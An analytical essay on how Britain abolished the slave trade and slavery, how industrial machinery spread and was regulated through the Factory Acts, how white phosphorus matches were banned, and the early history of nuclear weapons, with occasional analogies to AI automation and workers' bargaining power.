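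Even if Wright is correct, markets that opened after 1815 cannot explain Parliament's decision in 1807. They may have made emancipation easier to accept in 1833. But manufacturers who no longer need slavery have a reason to be indifferent to it, not to pay for ending it. When British free traders did take a side, in the 1840s, they wanted cheaper sugar from the slave plantations of Cuba and Brazil.

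Davis suggested a way to save part of Williams's argument. By the late eighteenth century, British employers relied less on harsh vagrancy laws and more on wages, because workers now wanted goods like sugar and tobacco and would work to buy them. Forced labour in the colonies began to seem outdated to both employers and workers. On this account, economic change helped end slavery by changing what people believed about work, while the plantations were still profitable.

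### Why a movement formed in the 1780s

Moral objections to slavery were very old. Roman lawyers had called it contrary to nature, but hardly anyone had tried to abolish it. The historian Christopher Brown, author of *Moral Capital* (2006), therefore thinks such objections alone explain little about abolition. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he describes a wide gap between holding a principle and feeling compelled to act on it.

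Brown told 80,000 Hours that the American Revolution helped close this gap. Quakers in Pennsylvania had spent decades persuading one another to give up their slaves, and one of them, Anthony Benezet, began writing for a wider public. When American colonists claimed natural rights against Parliament, Benezet and others asked about the natural rights of Africans. British writers called the colonists hypocrites for demanding liberty while owning slaves, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side proposed abolition, but both now treated slavery as somebody's fault, when people had previously seen it as the way the world worked. Britain could therefore show its virtue by opposing slavery.

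Losing the American colonies in 1783 made some of Britain's elite wonder what else was wrong with the empire. In 1787 a committee met in London to campaign against the slave trade, and Thomas Clarkson, a young Anglican, devoted his life to the campaign. Brown considers Clarkson the hardest individual to replace because he was the first person to imagine a national public movement on the subject.

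Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on religion. The core of the movement came from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. The law barred them from universities and many public offices. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church, which owned two plantations in Barbados, as parts of one corrupt system. Many also believed that God punished whole nations, and they took the loss of America as a warning. Like people in a race, they feared what would happen to their country if it failed to act, but they were more afraid of God's punishment than of France.

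### Winning Parliament

The campaign began with petitions. Parliament received 102 in 1788, with more than 60,000 signatures, and 519 in 1791–92, with about 390,000. Those 390,000 signatures equalled nearly a fifth of Britain's adult men, and more people had signed than had voted for that Parliament. Some signed against their own interests. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers told Parliament in 1789 that they expected to lose exports to Africa but wanted the slave trade banned anyway. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave who had bought his freedom, toured the country selling his autobiography.

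A boycott of slave-grown sugar also began in 1791. Wyman-McCarthy says in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that it brought together people of different classes and churches. Clarkson guessed that 300,000 people had joined. British sugar consumption rose 80 per cent between 1785 and 1805, so the boycott can't have hurt the planters much, but it gave women, who had no vote, a way to take part in the campaign.

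Abolition still needed an act of Parliament. About thirty members of the House of Commons, nicknamed the Saints and led by William Wilberforce, put abolition first. The West Indian planters and merchants had between twenty and thirty-six reliable votes. Both groups had to win over hundreds of members with other priorities. Politicians usually do this by trading votes, but the Saints agreed on little besides slavery, so they had nothing to trade. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the main parties backed them anyway for the sake of legitimacy. Supporting abolition let Conservatives show that an unelected elite listened to the public, at less risk to themselves than reforming Parliament. For the Whigs, the more liberal party, abolition was the item on their programme that met the least resistance.

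The war with France first blocked abolition and then helped it. In the 1790s the French revolutionaries freed the slaves in their colonies, so British conservatives came to see abolition as revolutionary. Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, and opposing slavery became patriotic again. In 1806 a new government brought in a bill to stop British merchants from supplying slaves to enemy colonies and to the islands Britain had captured. Ministers defended it as a war measure, since Britain might have to return those islands to France and had no reason to build them up. When an opponent accused the prime minister, Lord Grenville, of disguising abolition as national interest, he replied that if this were true "I should be glad indeed, not of the disguise, but of the abolition". The bill passed, and in February 1807 the Commons voted by 283 to 16 to end the rest of the slave trade.

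Kaufmann and Pape think the disguise fooled nobody. Brown takes the strategic reasons for abolition in 1807 more seriously. Fear of strengthening a rival is normally an argument against restraint, but in either case it gave cautious members a reason to vote for restraint.

### Revolt and emancipation

A revolt by enslaved people also changed Britain's calculation. In 1791 the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, a French colony and the richest in the Caribbean, rose against their owners. They defeated French, Spanish and British forces and founded Haiti in 1804. The revolt alarmed British conservatives and helped to stall abolition in the 1790s. It also removed the largest sugar producer from the market, so British planters could earn more and Britain had more to lose by ending the slave trade. But it made ending the trade much safer. In the 1780s France could have taken over the trade Britain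 gave up, whereas by 1807 it had lost its best colony to the rebels and much of its fleet at Trafalgar.

Abolitionists had hoped that planters who could no longer buy new captives would treat their slaves better. When this didn't happen, they began a campaign in 1823 to end slavery itself. That year, slaves in Demerara, in Guiana, rebelled, and at the end of 1831 a much larger revolt broke out in Jamaica, where the Baptist preacher Samuel Sharpe had planned a strike. Drescher notes that leaders in both places tried to limit violence and negotiate, which strengthened their supporters in Britain. By contrast, white militias in Jamaica killed hundreds of black people, burned Methodist and Baptist chapels and tried to court-martial two missionaries, which drew the attention of Methodists and Baptists in Britain.

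By then many members of these churches could vote. The Reform Act of 1832, which had nothing to do with slavery, widened the franchise, and Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate. Abolitionists had 1,300 local societies and published lists of candidates who had promised to support emancipation. Between 140 and 200 of those candidates won seats. In 1833 nearly 1.5 million people signed petitions, almost twice the number of voters in Britain. One petition from women was nearly half a mile long.

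Parliament passed emancipation that summer. It paid slave owners £20 million, or about £25 for each person freed, and gave nothing to the slaves, who had to keep working for their old masters as "apprentices" for several more years. Most abolitionists opposed the payment. Many members of Parliament disliked slavery but worried more about setting a precedent for confiscating property, and the payment won their support. Another round of petitions ended apprenticeship early, in 1838.

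### Counting the cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimated that ending the slave trade and slavery cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of their national income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

| Source of loss | Yearly average, as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including goods supplied to slave traders | 0.55% |
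| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |
| Total as published | 1.78% |

Two of the costs are small and easy to check. Compensation of £20 million, spread over sixty years, is about £333,000 a year, or 0.09 per cent of a national income of £370 million. The economic historian David Eltis estimated the cost of suppressing foreign slave traders at £12 million, which is about 0.05 per cent on the same basis.

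The rest is less certain. The eight items add up to 1.95 per cent rather than 1.78, and Kaufmann and Pape do not explain the difference. Compensation and suppression together come to only 0.14 per cent. Nearly everything else is business that Britain would supposedly have done if it had kept the slave trade. The true loss was smaller if the ships, money and workers moved into other business, as many surely did in a fast-growing economy. Some items were also transfers between Britons. Much of the compensation, for instance, went from taxpayers to slave owners living in Britain.

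A narrower comparison avoids most of these problems. History Reclaimed's *Britain, Slavery and Anti-Slavery* (2021), by a group that campaigns against what it regards as distorted history, cites Eltis's finding that Britain spent almost as much on suppressing the slave trade in 1816–62 as it had made in profits from it over the same number of years before 1807. About 5,000 British people also died in the effort, mostly sailors who caught tropical diseases.

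People may not have expected to pay this much. Animal Charity Evaluators, which studied abolition for lessons about social movements, concludes that supporters did not expect it to seriously damage the economy. For most people, signing a petition cost nothing. But opponents publicised the likely costs throughout, and Parliament persisted for decades after Britain began paying them. The compensation alone was projected to require a 4 per cent rise in taxes for ten years, when the national debt was already more than twice the size of the economy.

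### Sugar from Cuba and Brazil

Rivals continued the slave trade after Britain left it, as the opponents of abolition had predicted. In a Gresham College lecture, Daunton (2023) notes that Portuguese and Brazilian traders then dominated the trade, followed by the Spanish. About 525,000 captives a decade still crossed the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. British firms profited indirectly by supplying credit, insurance and cheap manufactured goods that helped finance the voyages.

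British planters could not replace the people they worked to death. Between 1807 and 1834, the slave population fell by about 11 per cent in Jamaica and 25 per cent in the newer sugar colonies. Even so, the British colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil combined until emancipation. After that, many freed people refused to work under plantation conditions, and output fell. In the thirty-five years after 1807, British West Indian production dropped by nearly a quarter, while production in the competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of the world's sugar fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent in 1850.

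Planters turned to indentured workers, who signed contracts for several years in return for their passage and could be imprisoned for leaving early. Hundreds of thousands came from India to Trinidad and Guiana on these terms. Unlike slaves, they were bound only until their contracts ended, but employers were again using the law to hold workers who would otherwise have left, as European lords had done with serfs. Even indentured labour did not make the colonies competitive again.

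For a while Britain protected them with tariffs. British consumers paid more than £5 million a year extra for sugar between 1835 and 1846, and in 1841 a government fell over its attempt to cut the duty on foreign sugar. In 1846 Parliament gave in to the demand for cheap food and began to equalise the duties on foreign and colonial sugar. In *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846*, Absell finds that British consumers gained considerably and that trade with the slave economies intensified. Greater demand for Cuban and Brazilian sugar increased the demand for slaves, and by the late 1840s slavers were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the trade's peak in the 1780s.

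The coalition had accepted higher taxes for emancipation, but it would not accept more expensive sugar indefinitely. Having ended slave labour in the colonies, it then removed the tariff that had made up for the loss.

### Patrols, treaties and gunboats

Britain had been trying to stop its rivals' slave trade since 1814, when 750,000 people signed petitions asking the government to raise the issue at the peace talks with France. Most slave-trading states soon agreed in principle to give up the trade, but the agreements were nearly worthless without verification. In peacetime the Royal Navy had no right to stop a foreign merchant ship, so Britain needed treaties that let each side search the other's vessels, set up joint courts to judge captured ships, and allowed those courts to condemn a ship fitted out for slaving even if it carried no captives. As long as one country refused, slavers could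 fly its flag, and they often used the American one.

The navy kept fewer than ten ships on the West African patrol before 1835 and about thirty after 1844. It seized some 1,600 ships and freed around 150,000 people. Eltis estimates that without British pressure of any kind, about 290,000 captives would have crossed the Atlantic between 1811 and 1860 in addition to the 2.25 million who did. By this estimate, British pressure reduced the traffic by only about 11 per cent, although the figure leaves out at least 250,000 people whom British traders would have carried if their own trade had stayed legal.

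There were several attempts to end the patrols because of their cost. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of how members of Parliament voted on the patrols. Gwee and Tan found that members who supported the patrols did so mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle. Kaufmann and Pape stress elections instead. From 1835 to 1857 the gap between the two main parties was usually smaller than the Dissenters' share of the vote, so neither party could risk offending them.

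Britain used force to end the slave trade to Brazil after treaties had failed. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and attacked slave depots on shore. In September Brazil passed a new law against the trade, and this time it enforced the ban. The trade to Cuba, the last large market, continued until 1867.

### Only once in history

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was far from inevitable. Part of his argument is that although slavery existed in most civilisations, a lasting campaign to abolish it appeared in only one place and spread from there. An episode summary from 80,000 Hours calls this a big clue that abolition was contingent. By contrast, the telephone and the jet engine each had more than one inventor at nearly the same time.

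The inference is weaker than it looks, because the first abolition movement could keep later ones from arising independently. Suppose that five countries were each likely to produce a movement within a century, and that the first to do so spent sixty years pressing the others to follow. Historians would still find only one independent case. The thousands of years without a movement are good evidence that farming societies rarely produced one, but much weaker evidence about societies with newspapers, mass petitions and factories, of which Britain was among the first. Brown rejects the idea that growing wealth makes people more humane, but thinks historians still need to re-examine how abolition and industrialisation were connected.

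There may also have been more than one abolition movement. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, the French had an antislavery society by 1788, and the slaves of Saint-Domingue freed themselves. Brown traces the American and British campaigns to the same political quarrel, which would make them one movement. Kaufmann and Pape believe foreign activists had almost no influence in Britain after the earliest stage. If they are right, the national movements were more independent than MacAskill's argument requires.

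Wyman-McCarthy points out that, in explaining why abolition was contingent, MacAskill emphasises the choices of activists, while Brown emphasises an unusual moment that made people willing to listen to them. Wyman-McCarthy adds that recent research describes several overlapping movements, with black and white activists using different arguments. Brown thinks that in 1750 any antislavery movement was very unlikely to form. Once a movement existed and kept coming back to Parliament, some kind of legal attack on slavery became far more likely. This makes the votes of 1807 and 1833 look less accidental than the meetings of the 1780s. It also fits the campaign's record of losing for almost twenty years and then succeeding soon after a change of government.

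### How much depended on British power

Britain lost the competition in sugar but remained the richest country in Europe. West Indian sugar was worth about 4 per cent of national income in 1805–06, and the rest of the economy was growing quickly. The new markets Wright describes help explain why Britain could bear the loss, though not why it chose to. A colony that depended on sugar could not have made the same choice so easily. The Quakers of Barbados, unlike those of Pennsylvania, never became significant abolitionists.

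For the first seven years after Britain left the slave trade, its rivals could not take full advantage of its withdrawal, because until 1814 Britain was at war with nearly all the other slave-trading nations and its navy would have attacked their ships anyway. Later Britain used its navy to push other countries out of the trade, but only when they were weak. It searched Portuguese ships without permission from 1839 until Portugal signed a satisfactory treaty, and it treated Brazil even more roughly. But it suspended its search agreement with France in 1845 after French protests, and it backed down from confrontations with the United States in 1841 and 1858. American ships were safe from search until Abraham Lincoln's government agreed to searches in 1862, during the Civil War.

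Smaller countries could withdraw from the slave trade without any of these advantages. In 1792 Denmark decided to ban its own trade from 1803, while Britain was still the leading slave trader and had promised nothing in return. Denmark's trade was much smaller than Britain's, and it had no means of stopping other countries from trading. Even with the world's strongest navy, Britain needed another sixty years after giving up its own trade to close it to its rivals.

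## Factory work and machinery in the industrial revolution

In the early eighteenth century, British families spun yarn and wove cloth at home. By the 1850s, machines in mills did nearly all the spinning and most of the weaving. Competition spread the machines to almost every place that could use them, and neither riots nor laws held them back for long. But competition explains much less about working conditions, such as the length of the working day, the minimum age of workers and the poisons they were exposed to.

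### The spread of the machines

Spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that machines cut this to 2,000 hours by 1780 and about 300 by 1795, so no hand spinner could match the price of machine-spun yarn. Spinners rioted against the machines in 1779 but gave up, probably because cheap yarn created a boom in weaving that gave them other work.

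The Luddites, who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, had no such boom to move into. Their complaints varied by trade. Stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire had used knitting frames for two centuries, and objected to employers who used them to make shoddy goods with cheap, untrained workers. Croppers in Yorkshire, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, wanted to keep out machines that did the trimming. Weavers in Lancashire attacked power looms. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that the Luddites opposed the owners' control over technology rather than technology itself. That is a fair description of the stocking knitters, but the croppers did want to stop a machine. Old laws had supported the croppers until Parliament repealed those laws in 1809.

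The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the counties with unrest, and Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised their knitters' pay for a while, but the croppers' trade collapsed. According to figures quoted by the historian E. P. Thompson, the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817, when more than a third of the county's 3,378 croppers had no work. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and at least 100,000 twenty years later.

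Some mill owners needed soldiers to keep their machines running, which complicates the claim that competition alone defeated the Luddites. French workers broke machines on a larger scale in 1789. Some historians think that fear of more unrest made French employers slower to mechanise, but France still mechanised.

Parliament also tried to keep the machines from Britain's rivals. It banned the export of cotton machinery in 1774, extended the ban to other industries, and had long forbidden skilled workers to take their trades abroad. The ban failed, as the founders of Mechanize point out, because thousands of workers knew how the machines worked and foreigners would pay for that knowledge. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 without any drawings and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, another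 emigrant, was soon building machines in what is now Belgium. British machine makers came to resent losing foreign orders because of the ban, and Parliament dropped the last of it in 1843.

In 1769, Richard Arkwright patented the type of machine that Slater later copied, so Americans got it about twenty years late. The ban accounts for only part of that delay, because Americans spent much of the period fighting a war and building a new country.

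### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Resistance may have worked better on farms. Threshing by hand, which loosens grain from its husks, provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy these machines. The riots spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents over the next two years. Some farmers received threatening letters signed by a fictional "Captain Swing".

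In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements mentioning the machines, added machines listed in farming surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without.

Something else could have brought both machines and riots to the same parishes, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and wheat was hard to grow on the heavy clay found in much of Britain. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. Soil type did not predict unrest before 1830 and was not related to population density, poor relief or how much grain a parish grew. If heavy soil affected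 riots only through the machines, the difference in riots between light and heavy soils was due to the machines.

By this method, each extra recorded machine led to about 6.4 more riots. That is implausibly large, but the advertisements used to count machines missed most of them. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had appeared in the advertisements. If the advertisements covered roughly one machine in nine, each actual machine led to closer to 0.7 riots. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which the poor used to keep animals.

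This is good evidence that machines caused resistance, but it doesn't measure whether resistance slowed their adoption. Caprettini and Voth suggest only that farmers may have bought fewer machines where they expected trouble. In *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the riots, and that the labourers had been far more effective than the Luddites. The courts had sentenced 252 people to death, executed 19 of them, and transported nearly 500 people to Australia.

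Farmers had less to lose than mill owners by giving in to rioters. Winter labour was cheap, and a farmer who put men out of work often had to help support them through local taxes. Tariffs limited competition from foreign grain. Even so, machine threshing was normal within a few decades, so the riots seem only to have delayed it.

### Who gained from the machines

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent but the average real wage by only 12 per cent. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who wrote in the 1840s that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Profits rose from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. From 1840 to 1900, by contrast, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

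In Allen's explanation, the new technology made capital scarce, which raised profits. Capitalists invested much of their profit in more machines and buildings. Once there was enough capital for the technology, wages rose along with output.

Other historians have produced quite different figures for the same sixty years:

| Estimate | Growth in output per worker, 1780–1840 | Growth in real wages, 1780–1840 |
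|---|---|---|
| Allen's figures in *Engels' pause* | 46% | 12% |
| Crafts, with Allen's own price index for wages | 38% | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | – | 35% |
| Clark | – | 46.5% |

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) makes the most damaging objection, which is that labour's share of national income has to be calculated by comparing wages with the prices of what workers produced, not what they bought. Workers produced a lot of cotton cloth, which was getting much cheaper, and bought a lot of food, which wasn't. With this correction, labour's share rose slightly, from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860. Profits still grew, but mostly at the expense of landowners. Some of the gain from cheap cloth also went to foreigners, because competition between British exporters pushed down the price.

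Gregory Clark's figures show the largest gains for workers, but neither Allen nor Crafts finds them convincing. Earlier historians had to guess how many days a year people worked, so *Unreal Wages?*, by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, used the pay of men on annual contracts. They concluded that people worked more days during the industrial revolution than historians had assumed. If so, part of the rise in income was pay for extra work.

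Averages also don't show what happened to particular trades. Acemoglu and Johnson report that hand-loom weavers earned 20 shillings a week in 1806 and just over 8 in 1820, while factory workers' pay stayed at around 10. They attribute the fall to the power loom. But Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, while the number of hand-loom weavers had grown from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000. Weaving was easy to learn, so overcrowding must have caused much of the decline in pay before power looms caused the rest.

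In *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, O'Connor doubts that these figures can tell us much about AI. The data are poor, and British workers then had no universal suffrage, legal unions or welfare state. Wage figures also leave out much of what people fought over, such as health, child labour and hours.

### The last hour

In 1830 Richard Oastler, a land agent and opponent of colonial slavery, wrote to a Leeds newspaper about "Yorkshire slavery", by which he meant children working thirteen hours a day in the mills around Bradford. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under 9, and limited those under 13 to 48 hours a week and those under 18 to 69. Earlier laws had relied on local magistrates for enforcement, but this one created four inspectors for the whole country. At first the inspectors had to rely on doctors to judge children's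 ages, because England didn't begin civil registration of births until 1837.

When campaigners sought a ten-hour day, the economist Nassau Senior argued in *Letters on the Factory Act* (1837) that it would ruin the cotton industry. He imagined a mill with £100,000 of capital, of which £80,000 went on the building and machines and £20,000 on cotton, coal and wages. The mill made goods worth £115,000 a year. It ran for eleven and a half hours a day, or twenty-three half-hours, so each half-hour produced £5,000 of the year's goods. Senior calculated that the first twenty half-hours replaced the capital, the next covered wear and tear, and the last two produced the entire net profit of £10,000, so a mill that closed an hour earlier would make no profit.

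The Spectator's *Mr. Senior's Golden Tooth* pointed out in 1844 that no owner replaces a whole mill every year. A reader replied that Senior must have meant the £20,000 for cotton and wages, which a mill spent and recovered about five times a year. That explains the £100,000, but Senior's argument still fails. *Senior's 'last hour'* (DeLong, 2018) explains that a mill that runs for less time also needs less working capital, because it uses less cotton, for example.

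The table applies this correction to Senior's mill. The third row assumes that wages fall with hours. The last row assumes that wages make up £30,000 of the £100,000 and that workers keep their full pay.

| Working day | Sales | Materials and wages | Wear and tear | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11½ hours | £115,000 | £100,000 | £5,000 | £10,000 |
| 10 hours, by Senior's method | £100,000 | £100,000 | £5,000 | −£5,000 |
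| 10 hours, with lower wages | £100,000 | £86,957 | £5,000 | £8,043 |
| 10 hours, with full pay | £100,000 | £90,870 | £5,000 | £4,130 |

A ten-hour day could still have more than halved the owner's profit, which is a serious cost but not ruin.

Senior's argument about foreign competition was better. Britain exported three-quarters of its cotton goods, and mills abroad commonly ran thirteen hours a day or more. If shorter hours raised British prices, he argued, foreign mills would gain customers, produce on a larger scale and cut their costs further, and Britain could never win the market back. Even the factory inspector Leonard Horner agreed that a ten-hour day would have "the most fatal consequences".

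Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act anyway in 1847. It covered women and anyone under 18, but most mills could not run without them, so it shortened the day for many men too. Workers had organised local committees to campaign for it, and male spinners knew they would benefit. Their allies included Anglican clergy, evangelicals such as Lord Ashley, and a few manufacturers. John Fielden, who took the bill through the Commons, was one of the country's largest cotton spinners. Many landowners also voted for it. It cost them nothing, and some wanted revenge on the manufacturers who had won the repeal of grain tariffs the year before. A slump also helped, because many mills were already working short hours.

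Some manufacturers may have gained from regulation. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the 1833 Act favoured large steam-powered mills over water-powered ones, which needed to run long hours when the rivers were high to make up for time lost in dry weather.

Mill owners at first avoided the ten-hour limit by employing people in shifts, until a compromise in 1850 set fixed opening hours and a 60-hour week. The industry kept growing, and British mills went from using about 600 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the mid-1840s to more than a billion in 1860. Output per worker rose too, according to *a wild and dangerous scheme* (2020), a post on the blog Angry Bear. Faster machines would have raised it in any case, so shorter hours may still have cost mills money, but the growth shows that Britain's lead was large enough to bear any such cost. When Indian mills began to threaten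 that lead in the 1870s, Lancashire manufacturers pressed for factory laws in India.

### Matches without white phosphorus

Match manufacturers used white phosphorus because it was cheap and made matches that lit on any rough surface. Its fumes could rot workers' jawbones, a disease known as phossy jaw. Safety matches made with red phosphorus had been on sale since the 1850s, but they cost more and lit only on a special strip.

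A country that banned white phosphorus matches risked losing business to countries that still made them. Finland and Denmark took that risk in the 1870s. Switzerland banned the matches in 1879 but repealed the ban three years later, after smugglers and illegal workshops had undermined it, and did not ban them again until 1898.

Suppose a case of white phosphorus matches costs 100 francs to make and a case of safe matches costs 105. A firm that switches to safe matches alone can lose customers everywhere because of the 5-franc difference. If its government bans the import and sale of white phosphorus matches as well as their manufacture, the firm is at a disadvantage only abroad. Each foreign country that adopts the same rule removes the disadvantage there too, and gives firms in the remaining countries a reason to switch, since they can no longer sell white phosphorus matches there.

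An earlier draft of the 1906 Bern Convention would have taken effect only if every country at the conference joined, and Japan as well, because Japan was a large exporter. But seven countries, including Germany, France and Italy, signed without that guarantee. Britain joined in 1908 and Japan in the 1920s.

A better substitute made this much easier. In 1898 Henri Sévène and Émile Cahen, two engineers in the French state match monopoly, patented a match that used a much safer phosphorus compound and still lit on any rough surface. French match workers had been striking over phosphorus and claiming compensation from the state, which gave the monopoly a strong reason to look for a safer match.

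The United States did not sign, partly because lawyers doubted that Congress had the power to ban manufacturing within a state. No state wanted to act alone and drive its factories to other states. In 1912 Congress put a tax of two cents on every hundred white phosphorus matches, more than the matches were worth, and banned their import and export. The Diamond Match Company held the American patent on the substitute, and its competitors had opposed restrictions because they feared that any restriction would give Diamond a monopoly. Most of that opposition ended after Diamond gave up the patent in 1911 at President Taft's request.

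White phosphorus matches were easy to restrict because the substitute cost little more, inspectors could test for the chemical, and no country's defence depended on the matches. This fits the Mechanize founders' rule that societies can restrict a technology that has good substitutes. But American firms went on using the cheaper white phosphorus for more than a decade after the safer match appeared, and stopped only when the tax made it unprofitable.

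### Power and the direction of technology

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that power affects both which machines people develop and the terms on which others work with them. Employers base hiring and wages on how much one more worker would add to output. Suppose ten people in a workshop make 100 chairs a month, and a new machine lets two people make 150. Average output per worker rises from 10 chairs to 75, but if a third worker would add nothing, the owner has no reason to hire one. If a machine creates new tasks, more workers can add to output, so the owner has a reason to hire them. Acemoglu and Johnson think this happened after about 1850, when railways and heavy industry created jobs in repair, design and clerical work. Workers were also gaining the vote and stronger unions, which helped them claim a share of the profits.

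Power sometimes influenced invention. After spinners went on strike in the 1820s, manufacturers asked the engineer Richard Roberts to build a machine that could spin without them. He built the self-acting mule, which people were calling "the Cast Iron Spinner" when Senior toured the mills in 1837. But it did not remove the spinners from Lancashire. The economic historian William Lazonick showed in 1979 that the men, helped by their unions, kept control of the new machines and of their assistants. Employers had more success putting women on the machines at lower pay in Glasgow, where they had defeated the spinners' union.

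These examples also show that workers' power can have the opposite effect to the one Acemoglu and Johnson hope for. Spinners who could stop a mill gave its owner a reason to automate their work. Similarly, *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) concludes that rising wages led to labour-saving inventions in Britain. In Allen's account, wages later recovered because capital had accumulated, without any change in the balance of power. Voting rights, unions and new kinds of work all grew as wages rose in the second half of the century, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed to the rise.

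The founders of Mechanize expect full automation to win in the long run whatever a society prefers. The history of the mills suggests that this depends on how much output the society would lose by acting on its preference. Cutting the day from eleven and a half hours to ten reduced working time by 13 per cent, a share that did not grow as machines improved. Protecting hand-loom weavers would have meant losing far more output. By the mid-1820s, a boy with two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home, and the gap was growing. A law that kept people involved in work done by AI would resemble the ten-hour day if it reduced output by a tenth. If it reduced output by nine-tenths, it would be more like a ban on power looms, and would probably last only if rival countries adopted it too.

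### Workers who cannot strike

Factory machinery took away many craftsmen's livelihoods, but it gave the remaining workers a new kind of power, because a strike cost an owner more when he had spent more on machines. A mill owner named Ashworth told the economist Nassau Senior that a labourer who puts down his spade leaves eighteen pence of capital idle, while a mill worker who walks out leaves £100 idle, more than 1,300 times as much.

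AI could break this connection. If AI systems can run the machines, or replace striking staff within a day, a walkout would not stop work. People whose tasks AI could not yet do would keep some power to strike, but as with the self-acting mule, each strike would give the employer another reason to automate those tasks.

Workers would still have the vote in many countries, which most British workers lacked in 1847. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, summarising Acemoglu and Johnson's paper, says that workers need both political and bargaining power to get their share of the gains from AI. The Factory Acts suggest that one kind of power can sometimes make up for a lack of the other. Children in the mills could neither vote nor organise effective strikes, but they still got legal protection because adults with more power took up their cause. Not all of these allies were selfless,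 but many could support the children without losing anything themselves, which might be harder for people who own shares in AI companies.

The hand-loom weavers had much less success. They asked Parliament for a minimum wage in 1808, and it refused. In 1835 a parliamentary committee heard at length about their poverty and supported a bill to regulate their pay, but the House of Commons rejected it. The weavers outnumbered the cotton mill workers and had plenty of public sympathy, but the country could get its cloth without them.

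## Nuclear weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning

Nuclear power, like white phosphorus matches, has good substitutes, since a country without reactors can burn coal or gas. Barnett and colleagues therefore set it aside as an easy case. They consider nuclear weapons the "true test" of whether people can control technology, because these weapons are far more powerful than anything else an army can buy. They think humanity failed that test, since many countries built the bomb and kept it despite international efforts to stop them.

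Nine countries have nuclear weapons, which is a failure if the aim was for nobody to have them. But many more countries could have built them, and most of those that began pursuing them stopped.

### The race with Germany

The United States set out to build a nuclear bomb because it feared Germany would get one first. German chemists had split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter of warning to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write. Szilard also urged other physicists to keep their work on fission secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study by Katja Grace which found that his efforts at secrecy had limited or ambiguous success.

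By the middle of 1942, the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. German physicists continued the work on a small scale but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The American effort, the Manhattan Project, grew to employ about 130,000 people and cost $2 billion. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. Germany surrendered the following May, ten weeks before the first American test.

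The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, after hearing in late 1944 that there was no German bomb. Nearly everyone else stayed. The other motives for building the bomb did not depend on a German rival. The United States was still fighting Japan, and its planners had discussed a Japanese target as early as 1943. Officials who had secretly spent $2 billion expected Congress to ask what the money had bought. Some wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union after the war, and many scientists wanted to know whether the bomb would work.

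### The Baruch Plan

For a short time after the Second World War, governments seriously discussed giving up the bomb. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear plants. No country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would hand over its bombs only once this system was working.

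The Soviet Union wanted to destroy the bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. Either order would have left one side exposed. The Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs.

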